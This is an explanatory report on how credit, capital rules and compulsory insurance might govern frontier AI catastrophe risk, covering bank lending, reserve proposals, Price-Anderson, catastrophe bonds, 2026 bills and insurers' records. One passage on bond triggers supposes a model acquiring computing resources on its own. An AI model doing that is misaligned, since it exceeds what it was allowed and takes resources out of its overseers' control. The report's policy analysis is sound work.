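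British policy is moving away from higher capital charges. In December 2025 the Bank of England announced the first cut in banks' capital requirements since the 2008 crisis, as The Standard reported in *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending*. In July 2026 the Bank proposed further changes to make it easier for banks to lend. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, must also support the government's economic policy where it can. The committee was looking for obstacles to long-term investment that it could help to remove, and a surcharge on AI loans would add one. It discussed this work alongside Britain's plans for data centres.

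### Where the money comes from

Anthropic's recent fundraising came mostly from shareholders. Its initial public offering in November 2026 raised about $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion, and seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26.0 billion of shares (Anthropic, 2026). Shortly before the offering, Anthropic was finalising a $15 billion revolving credit facility, a bank credit line that a company can use and repay as it likes, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s IPO is now expected to begin marketing in mid-October*. Pau's *Anthropic in Talks to Add Billions to Bank Credit Line* describes an earlier line of $2.5 billion.

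The new shares brought in nearly eight times as much as the $15 billion credit line could provide. Mowshowitz also counted $131 billion already on hand in October. A company with that much money may never borrow from its credit line, and the bank would then have no loan to call in.

Shareholders supply far more money but have limited control over how the company uses it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on general matters and a separate trust generally elects and removes a majority of the board. Shares meant mainly for business partners such as Google and Microsoft carry no votes, except where the law requires them.

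Business partners have another source of influence because they also supply the chips and computing services. Anthropic had committed to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure, 60 times the size of the bank line, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). A cloud company that cut off service would harm a developer more than any bank could, but it would lose one of its largest customers and hurt its own investment. Amazon and Google hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

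The companies that build data centres borrow far more. In January, in the Bank for International Settlements paper *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected them to turn from their own cash flow to debt. By November the Bank of England put AI-related bond sales by the largest cloud companies at more than $305 billion for the year, over twice the 2025 figure and about 8% of all bonds from companies with strong credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Morningstar also reports that the same companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. Many of the commitments support special purpose vehicles, companies set up to borrow for one project, such as a data centre, and repay the loan from the rent. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England called AI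 financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

Private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) has also grown. The Bank of England cited an OECD estimate that the share of private credit financing AI investment rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. The Bank for International Settlements considers these channels loosely regulated, according to *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026).

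The largest American bank groups had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private-credit vehicles and utilities involved in the AI build-out, according to the Federal Reserve's November report as summarised in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). Much of this exposure is to companies that would never train a frontier model. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private-debt vehicles hold the riskier debt.

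A higher risk weight on bank loans would not affect money from shareholders and suppliers, and it would affect bonds only if banks bought them. It would affect private credit only where banks lend to the funds. Life insurers follow separate capital rules, which their own regulators would have to change. The higher risk weight would still affect data-centre developers with weak credit, some of which were already struggling with rising interest rates, and higher building costs might slow the whole industry a little.

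Safety covenants would face the same separation between borrowers and the companies that train models. When a special purpose vehicle borrows to build a data centre, the covenants bind the vehicle, not the AI developer, which is its tenant or a customer of its tenant. The lender could insist on safety terms in the lease, but a clause that let the landlord shut the data centre after a safety breach would put the lender's own money at risk, because the rent repays the loan.

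### Earlier attempts to govern through credit

Lenders have used safety terms longest in project finance, where the borrower repays a loan for a dam, mine or pipeline from the project's income. Ten banks adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary code for such lending, in 2003, and more than 130 institutions eventually joined. The bank sorts each project by the social and environmental harm it could do. For projects that could do the most harm, the borrower must assess the effects, consult the people affected, write a management plan and accept an independent review. The loan agreement then includes a covenant to follow the plan.

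Researchers know more about the banks that adopted the Equator Principles, a voluntary code on social and environmental risk in project finance, than about the code's effect on projects. Bert Scholtens and Lammertjan Dam compared adopters with non-adopters. The adopters were larger and had stronger social and environmental policies, but such banks may have been more willing to sign. Loan terms are usually confidential, so outsiders can seldom check whether a covenant changed what a borrower built.

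In 2016 seventeen banks, most of them signatories to the Equator Principles, lent $2.5 billion for the Dakota Access oil pipeline. The version of the code then in force generally accepted compliance with national law as sufficient in wealthy countries such as the United States. After protests by the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe and its supporters, ING, BNP Paribas and DNB sold their shares of the loan. The pipeline opened in June 2017. In 2024 four of the largest American banks left the Equator Principles, a year before the banks' net-zero alliance shut down.

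Banks using the code could adopt detailed standards from the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector lender. No equivalent standards exist for frontier AI. A loan covenant could refer to the developer's own safety framework, but the developer writes that framework and could make it undemanding.

Under a sustainability-linked loan, a company that misses its targets pays a higher interest rate instead of defaulting, and one that meets them pays a lower rate. In 2017 Philips agreed a €1 billion credit line with an interest rate that depended on its sustainability score, and many companies followed. The adjustment is commonly 0.1 percentage points or less. At 0.05 points, a company with a $1 billion loan saves or pays an extra $500,000 a year. Kai Du, Jarrad Harford and David Shin compared such borrowers with similar companies and found no improvement in their environmental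 and social performance after they took out the loans. The banks benefited by attracting more deposits. In 2023 the FCA criticised the market for weak incentives and unambitious targets.

Withdrawing credit has had stronger effects, at least where borrowers could not replace it. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that coal companies that depended more on banks with policies of leaving the industry ended up with less debt and were more likely to close plants. Marcin Kacperczyk and José-Luis Peydró found that high-emission companies around the world borrowed and invested less after their banks made climate commitments, but their environmental performance did not improve. The banks had moved their lending to other companies.

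From 2013 the US Justice Department pressed banks over their dealings with payday lenders and some other businesses, in a campaign called Operation Choke Point, which still comes up in disputes over account closures. Kunal Sachdeva and three colleagues tracked the affected companies in confidential loan data. They found that the targeted banks cut lending to these companies, but most of the companies borrowed from other banks on similar terms, and their total debt, profits and investment did not fall.

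Lending also shifts when regulators raise capital requirements. Between 1998 and 2007, British regulators set a separate requirement for each bank they supervised. Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek found that banks facing higher requirements lent less, while British branches of foreign banks, which these rules did not cover, lent more. The extra lending offset about a third of the reduction.

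The coal studies are the better guide to small data-centre developers, which may have few other lenders. The largest model developers are more like the companies in the Choke Point study, but have even more alternatives.

Expensive credit can also make a company behave worse. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that heavily polluting American companies became more polluting when their financing costs rose, perhaps because a company short of money favours quick returns over long-term investment. An AI developer under the same pressure could release a model early or spend less on testing.

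### Capital requirements for AI developers

Peter Chatwell, a former investment bank trader who now works on explainable AI, has proposed applying capital rules directly to AI developers. He compares frontier developers to bank trading desks before the 2008 crisis, when competition pushed traders to take more risk than their managers could control. He also sees moral hazard in developers' safety researchers receiving pay and shares from the companies whose risks they assess.

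Under his scheme, each developer would hold a reserve in proportion to the danger of its models. The base would be revenue from tokens, the small pieces of text that customers pay a model to process. Chatwell offers these figures as an illustration:

- 1% to 3% of token revenue for a narrow system with more than 80% of its outputs formally verified, meaning that someone has proved mathematically that they are correct;
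- 5% to 10% for a general frontier model that has passed standard tests and attacks by outside testers;
- 20% to 35% or more for a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody can verify.

The developer would bear the cost of the reserve before any accident, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If all of it counted as token revenue, the reserve would be $11.6 billion at 35% and $3.3 billion at 10%. If holding money in reserve cost the company 5% a year, moving to the lower rate would save it about $415 million a year. That is about twice the cost of the $200 million safety measure, so this incentive could work where the surcharge on bank loans would not. The incentive would be weaker for a company with plenty of idle cash, and the reserve would pay for about 2% of a $500 billion catastrophe.

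Chatwell's reserve differs from bank capital, despite the comparison with Basel rules. A bank lends out its capital, and the requirement only sets how much of its lending shareholders must fund. A developer that has raised most of its money by selling shares would easily meet such a requirement, so the proposal works only as a requirement to set money aside.

One reader objected that banks hold capital because their losses spread directly to depositors and other lenders, whereas AI companies do not lend. The reader added that the people most worried about AI fear extinction more than financial loss. Chatwell agreed that the non-financial harm matters more, but answered that the financial cost is the part policymakers can control. He suggested that regulators could instead charge the businesses that use AI models, which would then prefer safer suppliers.

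The harder objection is that nobody can yet measure the risk weight. Banks estimate theirs from many years of corporate repayment records. Even so, when the Basel Committee had 32 large banking groups assess the same borrowers in 2013, their estimates differed enough to move a bank's capital ratio by as much as 2 percentage points in either direction from a 10% benchmark. No such records exist for AI catastrophes. Formal proof requires an exact statement of what a correct output is, which is possible for some software but not for medical advice or a conversation. Chatwell accepts that the scheme needs measures that developers cannot easily game, and wants independent researchers to produce them.

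A supporter could reply that bank rules also started crudely. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, gave almost every company loan the same 100% weight, yet average capital ratios at large banks in the main economies rose from 9.3% that year to 11.2% in 1996. But banks also learned to choose the riskier loans within each category, since those paid more and needed no extra capital. AI developers would have a similar incentive to pass the tests for the tier with the lowest charge, whether or not their models became safer. Regulators could instead base the tiers on the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure, but then a developer could not lower the charge by taking more care.

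## How compulsory insurance for AI catastrophes would work

Under Chatwell's reserve, regulators would measure how dangerous each developer is. Compulsory insurance, a legal duty to hold liability cover as a condition of doing business, would give that job to an insurer, which loses money if it measures badly. The economic case for compulsory insurance starts with developers that could not pay for the harm they might cause.

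### How owners choose their level of care

Suppose a developer has assets worth A and could cause harm worth H. It spends c(x) a year to reach a level of care x, and the yearly chance of disaster, p(x), falls as x rises. Society does best when the developer minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

c(x) + p(x) × H

The owners cannot lose more than A, so they minimise a smaller sum, in which min(H, A) means whichever of the two is less:

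c(x) + p(x) × min(H, A)

When H is much larger than A, they stop spending on care too soon.

Now suppose the law requires cover up to a limit L. An insurer that could observe the developer's care, and charged exactly what it expected to pay out, would set the premium at p(x) × min(H, L). The owners would still lose whatever harm exceeded the limit, until their assets ran out. Adding both to the cost of care gives:

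c(x) + p(x) × min(H, L + A)

The insurance adds L to the losses that the owners take into account. They pay for that added risk every year, whether or not a disaster happens, so few would buy the insurance voluntarily.

Moral hazard weakens the incentive to take care if the premium stays the same however careful the developer is. The owners then weigh only the losses they would still bear, and a disaster smaller than the policy limit costs them nothing extra.

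A small developer might have $500 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion disaster. A safety measure costing $15 million a year would remove that risk, and removing it would be worth $20 million a year to society.

| Situation | What the measure saves the developer each year | Does the developer adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $5 million | No |
| $2 billion cover, premium falls with care | $20 million | Yes |
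| $2 billion cover, premium ignores care | Nothing | No |
| $2 billion cover, premium falls with care, but courts would hold the developer liable only one time in four | $5 million | No |

Insurance with a fixed premium gives this developer less reason to take care than having no insurance. An insurer could make the developer pay the first part of any loss, but if that part were $100 million, the safety measure would save the developer only $1 million a year. The insurer would do better to refuse cover until the developer adopted the measure, since a developer could not operate without a policy.

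The result is different for a large company, such as the $50 billion developer in the earlier examples. With a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk, a $2 billion policy would raise the owners' expected loss from $50 million to $52 million a year, still far below the $200 million cost of the safety measure. For the premium alone to raise the expected loss to $200 million, the policy would have to cover $150 billion. Trout estimates that no company today holds more than about $20 billion of cover for property damage and liability.

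Trout therefore doubts that the judgment-proof problem is the main reason the largest developers take too little care. In 2025 he thought a $20 billion judgment could bankrupt several of the start-ups, possibly including Anthropic, but Anthropic has since raised more than four times that sum in its public offering. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash.

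He puts more weight on the race for market share, founders' overconfidence and how easily rivals can copy safety research. A company that pays for a new safety technique bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its competitors. An insurer that covered every developer would benefit whichever of them used the technique, so it would have more reason to fund the research. On this view, compulsory cover helps mainly through what the insurer does, such as funding safety research, and researchers disagree about how often insurers do such work in practice.

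### Why the liability rules matter

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. In the last row of the table, courts seldom hold the developer liable, so the insurer expects to pay little and charges a low premium, which gives the developer no reason to buy the safety measure.

Under ordinary negligence law, victims must show that the developer took less care than a reasonable company would have, and most of the evidence is inside the company. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, the developer could also argue that the terrorist, not the model, caused the deaths. Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless, but they must still prove that the model caused the harm.

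Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or do $1 billion of property damage. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Contracts that shift these costs to customers would be void. The summary lists no duty to hold insurance, so a company might still be unable to pay victims, even though they would have a stronger case against it.

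A developer and its customers can agree in advance who pays for an accident, but their contract cannot settle this for anyone else. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) point out that people outside the contract had no chance to bargain.

The liability rule also affects how the insurer behaves. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. Trout warns that a single insurer for all AI developers could therefore keep claims down by keeping the industry's standards low. Strict liability removes that incentive, because the insurer pays regardless of the industry's standards.

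Trout (2024) proposed in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that liability should also be exclusive and limited. If only the developer is liable, its customers and suppliers need no catastrophe cover of their own, and insurers can put all the money they are willing to risk into one policy. A limit on liability makes that policy easier to sell, but victims bear part of the harm.

Courts could also make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal by the law professor Gabriel Weil for larger punitive damages after near misses. Suppose an incident did $10 million of damage but had a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing $50 billion. A court could add $500 million in punitive damages for the expected harm, and a large developer could pay it. Other scholars would restrict punitive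 damages because they make liability harder to insure.

### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States has combined insurance with special liability rules for nuclear power since 1957. The Price-Anderson Act requires reactor owners to hold insurance, makes them share losses above that amount, and caps what they can owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the agency that licenses American reactors, gives the size of each layer as of July 2025:

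1. The owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. If a court finds that this may not be enough, each owner can owe up to 5% more, about $7.9 million per reactor.
3. Above roughly $16 billion, Congress must decide whether to provide further relief.

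Only American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells the first layer. It charged the average site about $1.5 million in 2025, or 0.3% of the $500 million limit. Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, in annual instalments, as the American Nuclear Society notes. Because every owner would help pay for an accident at another owner's plant, each has a financial reason to care how the others run their reactors.

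In return for the cap, owners must assume all liability to the public and waive most of their legal defences, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). If a supplier's faulty valve causes an accident, the owner's insurance still pays. Most other countries with nuclear power go further and allow victims to sue only the operator. The American scheme has a similar financial effect because its insurance covers anyone who may be liable.

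The most serious American test of nuclear insurance was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers advanced money to families who had to leave their homes and later paid more than 600 people and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million. The first layer of insurance provided up to $140 million at the time, so no other reactor owner had to contribute.

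A larger accident would exceed the scheme's funds. In 2016 Japan's government estimated that compensation and decontamination after the Fukushima disaster would cost about 13.5 trillion yen, then worth more than $100 billion and over six times the American total. The cap also weakens the incentive to take care, because it replaces A in the formula with a smaller number for any owner that could have paid more. American nuclear safety therefore depends heavily on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licences and inspections.

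The industry layer would be harder to copy for AI. The operators of 95 reactors can raise $15 billion by paying $158 million per reactor, while five frontier developers would have to pay $3 billion each. Some could afford that. But the same kind of attack or design flaw might affect several companies' models in the same month, so several of the companies sharing the loss would also have caused it.

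### Trout's two designs

In a 2025 article, Trout compares a badly designed insurance requirement with a better one. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
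| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add them | Insurers may not exclude biological, chemical, nuclear or infrastructure disasters |
| Who may sell | Almost any insurer, including a subsidiary | Highly rated insurers, and no subsidiary that covers only its parent |

He expects the shallow version to be easy to buy and nearly useless. Several insurers would compete for customers in a new market, keep prices low and learn about the risk from losses. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. The largest companies would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent. When Google's parent pays a premium to its own captive, the money stays in the group and no outsider has a reason to inspect Google's models.

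Under the deep version, buyers would have trouble finding cover. After talking to insurers, Trout thinks a few would sell up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects insurers to stop selling much past $500 million. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover now, though for ordinary lawsuits, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

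The quoted prices, 6% to 10% of the limit, are rough because they come from conversations, but cyber insurance typically costs only 0.05% to 0.5%. Much of the 6% to 10% is a charge for insurers' uncertainty about the risk. If it covered only expected losses, they would have to expect a full payout every 10 to 17 years.

Insurers are also reluctant because there are too few AI developers to spread the risk across. If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at the same rates, the insurer would collect $600 million to $1 billion a year. One disaster in the first year could cost it at least twice that. Car insurers avoid this problem because they have millions of customers, few of whom crash on the same day.

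Trout proposes that policymakers encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they could not agree on one, the government would create a joint underwriting association, which forces insurance companies to offer the cover together. Nuclear power has both kinds of institution. American Nuclear Insurers sells liability cover, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual, sells reactor owners at least $1.06 billion of cover per site for cleaning up their own plants.

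A mutual would return any surplus to its members and could borrow engineers from them, which would help because most people who understand frontier models work for the developers. It would also depend less on outside insurers' money, since five members could fund a $2 billion policy with $400 million each. But the insurer would belong to the companies it was supposed to restrain, and those companies are fierce rivals with secrets to protect. Trout argues that a mutual can keep its distance from any single member, though this is less reassuring if all of them would like looser rules.

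The premium would be a small expense for the largest developers. At 6% to 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, about 0.4% to 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A 25% discount would save $30 million to $50 million, far less than the $200 million cost of the safety measure in the earlier example. An insurer could have far more influence by refusing to sell. If no other insurer met the legal requirements, its refusal would halt the developer's work, a power people usually associate with a licensing agency.

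Part of Trout's answer to the pricing problem is that even a crude premium helps. An insurer that cannot judge how careful a developer is can base the premium on the developer's size, its revenue or the industries that use its products. Such a premium discourages developers from growing quickly, which Trout sees as a benefit because he thinks competition has pushed them to deploy models too fast and too widely. The argument is sound in principle, but a premium of half a percent of revenue would have only a small effect.

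Even if every part of the deep design worked, $2 billion would pay for 2% of a $100 billion disaster and 0.4% of a $500 billion one. The developer would have to pay the rest until its assets ran out. Victims, their own insurers and any public relief fund would bear the remaining loss.

### Other ways to pay for the remainder

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues argue that governments already insure AI catastrophes for free, because no government could credibly refuse to help after one. If the government made this guarantee explicit, it could ask for premiums, better security or more disclosure in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of whether models help people make weapons, which no private company could run.

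*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance (insurance for insurers) for the largest. CSIS recommends a similar federal layer for losses above those covered by about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. It wants Congress to prepare the law now and activate it once insurers have data on losses. CSIS does not ask for compulsory cover because its main worry is that businesses will stop adopting AI if they cannot insure it.

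With a $20 billion industry pool, taxpayers would pay $79.5 billion of a $100 billion disaster. If the government put the chance of such a disaster at one in a thousand each year, it would need to charge the industry about $80 million a year to break even. Governments often charge less than the break-even price. Trout and colleagues describe the federal terrorism insurance programme, which Congress created after the September 2001 attacks, as a plain subsidy and cite evidence of moral hazard.

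Congress would also have to define exactly what counts as an AI catastrophe. CSIS cites the drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over a claim of about $1.4 billion for the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. The parties settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack.

A second proposal would make rival developers pay instead of taxpayers. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, suggests that when a catastrophe costs more than the responsible company can pay, the other frontier developers should jointly cover the rest. Each would pay according to how risky it is, which regulators might estimate from computing power, model size and AI revenue. State guaranty funds work in a similar way when an insurance company fails.

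Friedman hopes developers would then watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards. Requiring the company at fault to go bankrupt first would limit moral hazard, since its owners would still lose everything. He also considers a lower threshold, because a bankrupt developer might have been close to a safety breakthrough, or might sell its technology to someone less careful.

If a developer with $30 billion of assets and a $2 billion policy caused the $100 billion disaster, its four rivals would owe $68 billion, or $17 billion each on average. That would get more money to victims than any policy on the market, and it would give each developer a large stake in the others' conduct. But investors would probably sell shares in every AI company after such an event, so the rivals would be least able to pay just when they owed the money. Victims would bear any losses the rivals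 couldn't cover. A careful developer might also resent paying for a reckless one whose laboratories it had no right to inspect. Friedman's scheme also needs working liability law, because nobody owes a share until a court has found someone liable.

Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors before any accident. A separate company would hold the money in safe assets, and the developer would pay investors a high yearly return. If a specified disaster happened, some or all of the money would pay for the damage, and investors would lose that amount.

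AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) estimates that developers would pay 10% to 14% a year on bonds covering AI catastrophes. This assumes that investors expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand an additional return of four to six times that. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of bonds. The article suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. It also proposes raising or lowering each developer's payment according to an independent safety score.

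No such bond yet existed in May 2026, partly because the market had not accepted a trigger for payment, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). Paying only after a court judgment would be accurate but slow. Paying when an instrument detects a specified event, such as a model acquiring computing resources on its own, would be fast but could fail to pay out after a real disaster. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments about whose model was responsible, but it would weaken each developer's incentive to reduce its own risk.

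Bonds that insure against earthquakes appeal to investors who want to spread their risks, because an earthquake does not usually move the stock market much. An AI catastrophe, however, would hit AI shares at the same time as the bonds that insure against it. Trout and colleagues add that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and that somebody would still have to study each developer before investors could judge the price. A failed bond sale might show only that investors could not judge the danger, though the AI Frontiers article treats it as useful information about how great the danger is.

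| Arrangement | Cover for a $100 billion disaster | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One $2 billion policy | $2 billion from the insurer | The developer, then victims |
| A fund the size of Price-Anderson's | About $16 billion from insurers and the industry | Victims, unless Congress votes relief |
| Federal reinsurance above a $500 million policy and a $20 billion pool | $20.5 billion from insurers and the industry | Taxpayers |
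| Shared residual liability | Whatever the responsible developer has insured | The responsible developer, then its rivals, then victims |
| $500 million of catastrophe bonds | $0.5 billion from investors | The developer, then victims |

Human extinction would leave nobody to make a claim. Trout accepts that no company could insure against it, but expects that precautions against smaller catastrophes would make extinction less likely too.

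### Laws and bills in 2026

Probably no legislature had required frontier developers to hold catastrophe cover by December 2026. A CSIS review of that year's American measures describes none that would require it. The Illinois law from July requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Connecticut will license up to five organisations to verify AI systems from July 2027, and companies that choose to take part will gain an evidentiary advantage in lawsuits. The draft FRONTIER Act (2026), from the US House of Representatives, centres on independent evaluation and reporting. The European Union's AI Act generally requires the bodies that certify high-risk systems to carry insurance, but not the companies that train general-purpose models.

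Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability. California's SB 813 would protect companies from some lawsuits if a licensed private body had certified their systems. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would free a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reported that OpenAI backed the bill in April. If such a bill passed, compulsory insurance would achieve little in that state, because victims of an ordinary accident could claim nothing from a developer that had published its documents, and insurers generally refuse to cover harm that a policyholder causes on purpose.

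## What insurers have done in practice, and whom they answer to

A law requiring AI developers to buy insurance would reduce danger only if insurers then found out which developers were careless, and charged them more or turned them away. Insurers have had decades to do this in other fields. They did it well with fuel tanks but, for many years, badly with computer networks. Nuclear reactors are the closest comparison with AI catastrophes because serious accidents are so rare, but their rarity also makes insurers' record with reactors the hardest to judge.

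### Nuclear power

American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the first layer of reactor liability cover, serves only the nuclear industry. Trout reports that it employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects the plants. The inspections produce an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's basic premium. The factor correlates with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reports and with a safety index that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, usually keeps private. This suggests that the insurer can tell well-run plants from badly run ones.

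It is less clear whether the surcharge makes plants safer. Even a 50% surcharge on the average premium would add only about $750,000 a year to the costs of a business that sells hundreds of millions of dollars of electricity. The inspectors' advice may do more to improve safety.

Insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers were allowing for serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's 1975 estimate was once in 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 analysis of actual events as showing that the insurers were closer. But premiums also cover overheads and uncertainty, so a frequency inferred from them can be high even if insurers have no special insight.

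If the rate had stayed at one in 400, American reactors would have had about ten such accidents since 1980, but they have had none. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, writes that critical safety incidents have fallen more than tenfold and gives insurers part of the credit. Government inspectors and the industry's own institute were working on the same plants over the same years, so the trend alone cannot show how much each group contributed.

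The nuclear record shows that a specialist insurer can study a rare disaster and set a defensible price for covering it. Engineers knew how a reactor could melt down and could count the smaller failures that might lead to a meltdown. Even so, the government's 1975 estimate, which added up the chances of such failures, was probably far too low. An AI insurer would lack this help, because there is no agreed account of the steps by which an AI model would cause a catastrophe.

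### Cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff think cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data loss, is the better guide to AI. Cyber insurers typically assess a company with a long security questionnaire. The form may show that the company uses multi-factor authentication, but it often misses how the company has set it up, such as whether it protects the accounts an intruder would most want. Insurers could inspect more closely, but brokers and customers press them to keep the process light, and a customer who dislikes the questions can go elsewhere.

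Because insurers couldn't measure each company's risk, they mostly set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that spent $1 million on better security might pay the same premium as before, while the insurer gained from the lower chance of a claim.

Insurers also lacked data. American companies had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, so early policies covered little besides data breaches. Insurers' own claims files had gaps too, because the lawyers whom insurers supplied after an attack sometimes did not want anyone to record which defences had been in place, for fear that the information would come out in a lawsuit. This reduced the attacked company's liability but made it harder for everyone to learn how to prevent the next attack.

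In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, rose far faster than insurers had expected. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout dates the surge in losses to 2020 and 2021 and blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. Schwarcz and Wolff write that claims were already climbing in 2019. If so, the pandemic cannot be the whole explanation.

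Trout's broader defence is that insurers priced the market as a whole quite well. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of the premiums they collected that year. By his own standard, a figure below 40% suggests that insurers overcharged customers as a group. He accepts that this does little to show whether careful customers paid less than careless ones, which is what would make customers more careful.

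Insurers did improve. Trout reports that they now agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each computer for intruders, and that they scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual form. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers often lack good evidence about which controls work best. A requirement can change what companies do even when no one knows how many attacks it prevented.

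Cyber insurers took more than 20 years to reach this point, even with many attacks to learn from. An insurer of AI catastrophes would have no past catastrophes to learn from, and would be assessing a handful of companies whose technology changes every few months.

### Fuel tanks and factory pollution

The strongest evidence that insurers can prevent accidents comes from petrol stations. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, with cover of at least $1 million per incident. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana each set up a public fund to provide this cover. An owner typically paid $100 per tank each year, whether the tank was new or rusting, and a fuel tax supplied most of the funds' money.

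By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund. Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy private insurance. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference as a natural experiment. The study followed about 236,000 tanks over 14 years and compared the change in Michigan's leaks with the change in Illinois and a third state that also kept its fund.

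The share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% in Michigan relative to its neighbours. The drop prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million, at an average of $125,000 per clean-up.

Insurers' premiums and coverage rules led owners to close or replace leak-prone tanks sooner. One large insurer charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. Over 30 years, the lower premiums on a double-walled tank were worth more than $5,300 in present value, while the tank cost only about $3,000 extra. Another insurer refused to cover old bare-steel tanks without corrosion protection.

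Private insurance also gave owners a reason to hide leaks, because a leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues think hiding was rare because owners faced a penalty of $11,000 a day for not reporting a leak, inspectors tested the ground when an owner removed a tank, and buyers tested it before they bought the site. The study relies on one change in one state, so anything else that affected Michigan's tanks after 1995 could account for part of the result.

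The study compared insurance priced by risk with insurance at a flat price, and every group in it was insured. Michigan's experience therefore supports the earlier arithmetic, in which a fixed premium removed a developer's reason to take care, but it doesn't show whether insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones would have been. A related paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), comes closer to answering that. It found that insurance can produce the right amount of care where fines fail because small firms escape them through bankruptcy. Frontier developers are few and mostly very large, but a start-up with a dangerous model might escape fines in the same way as a petrol station.

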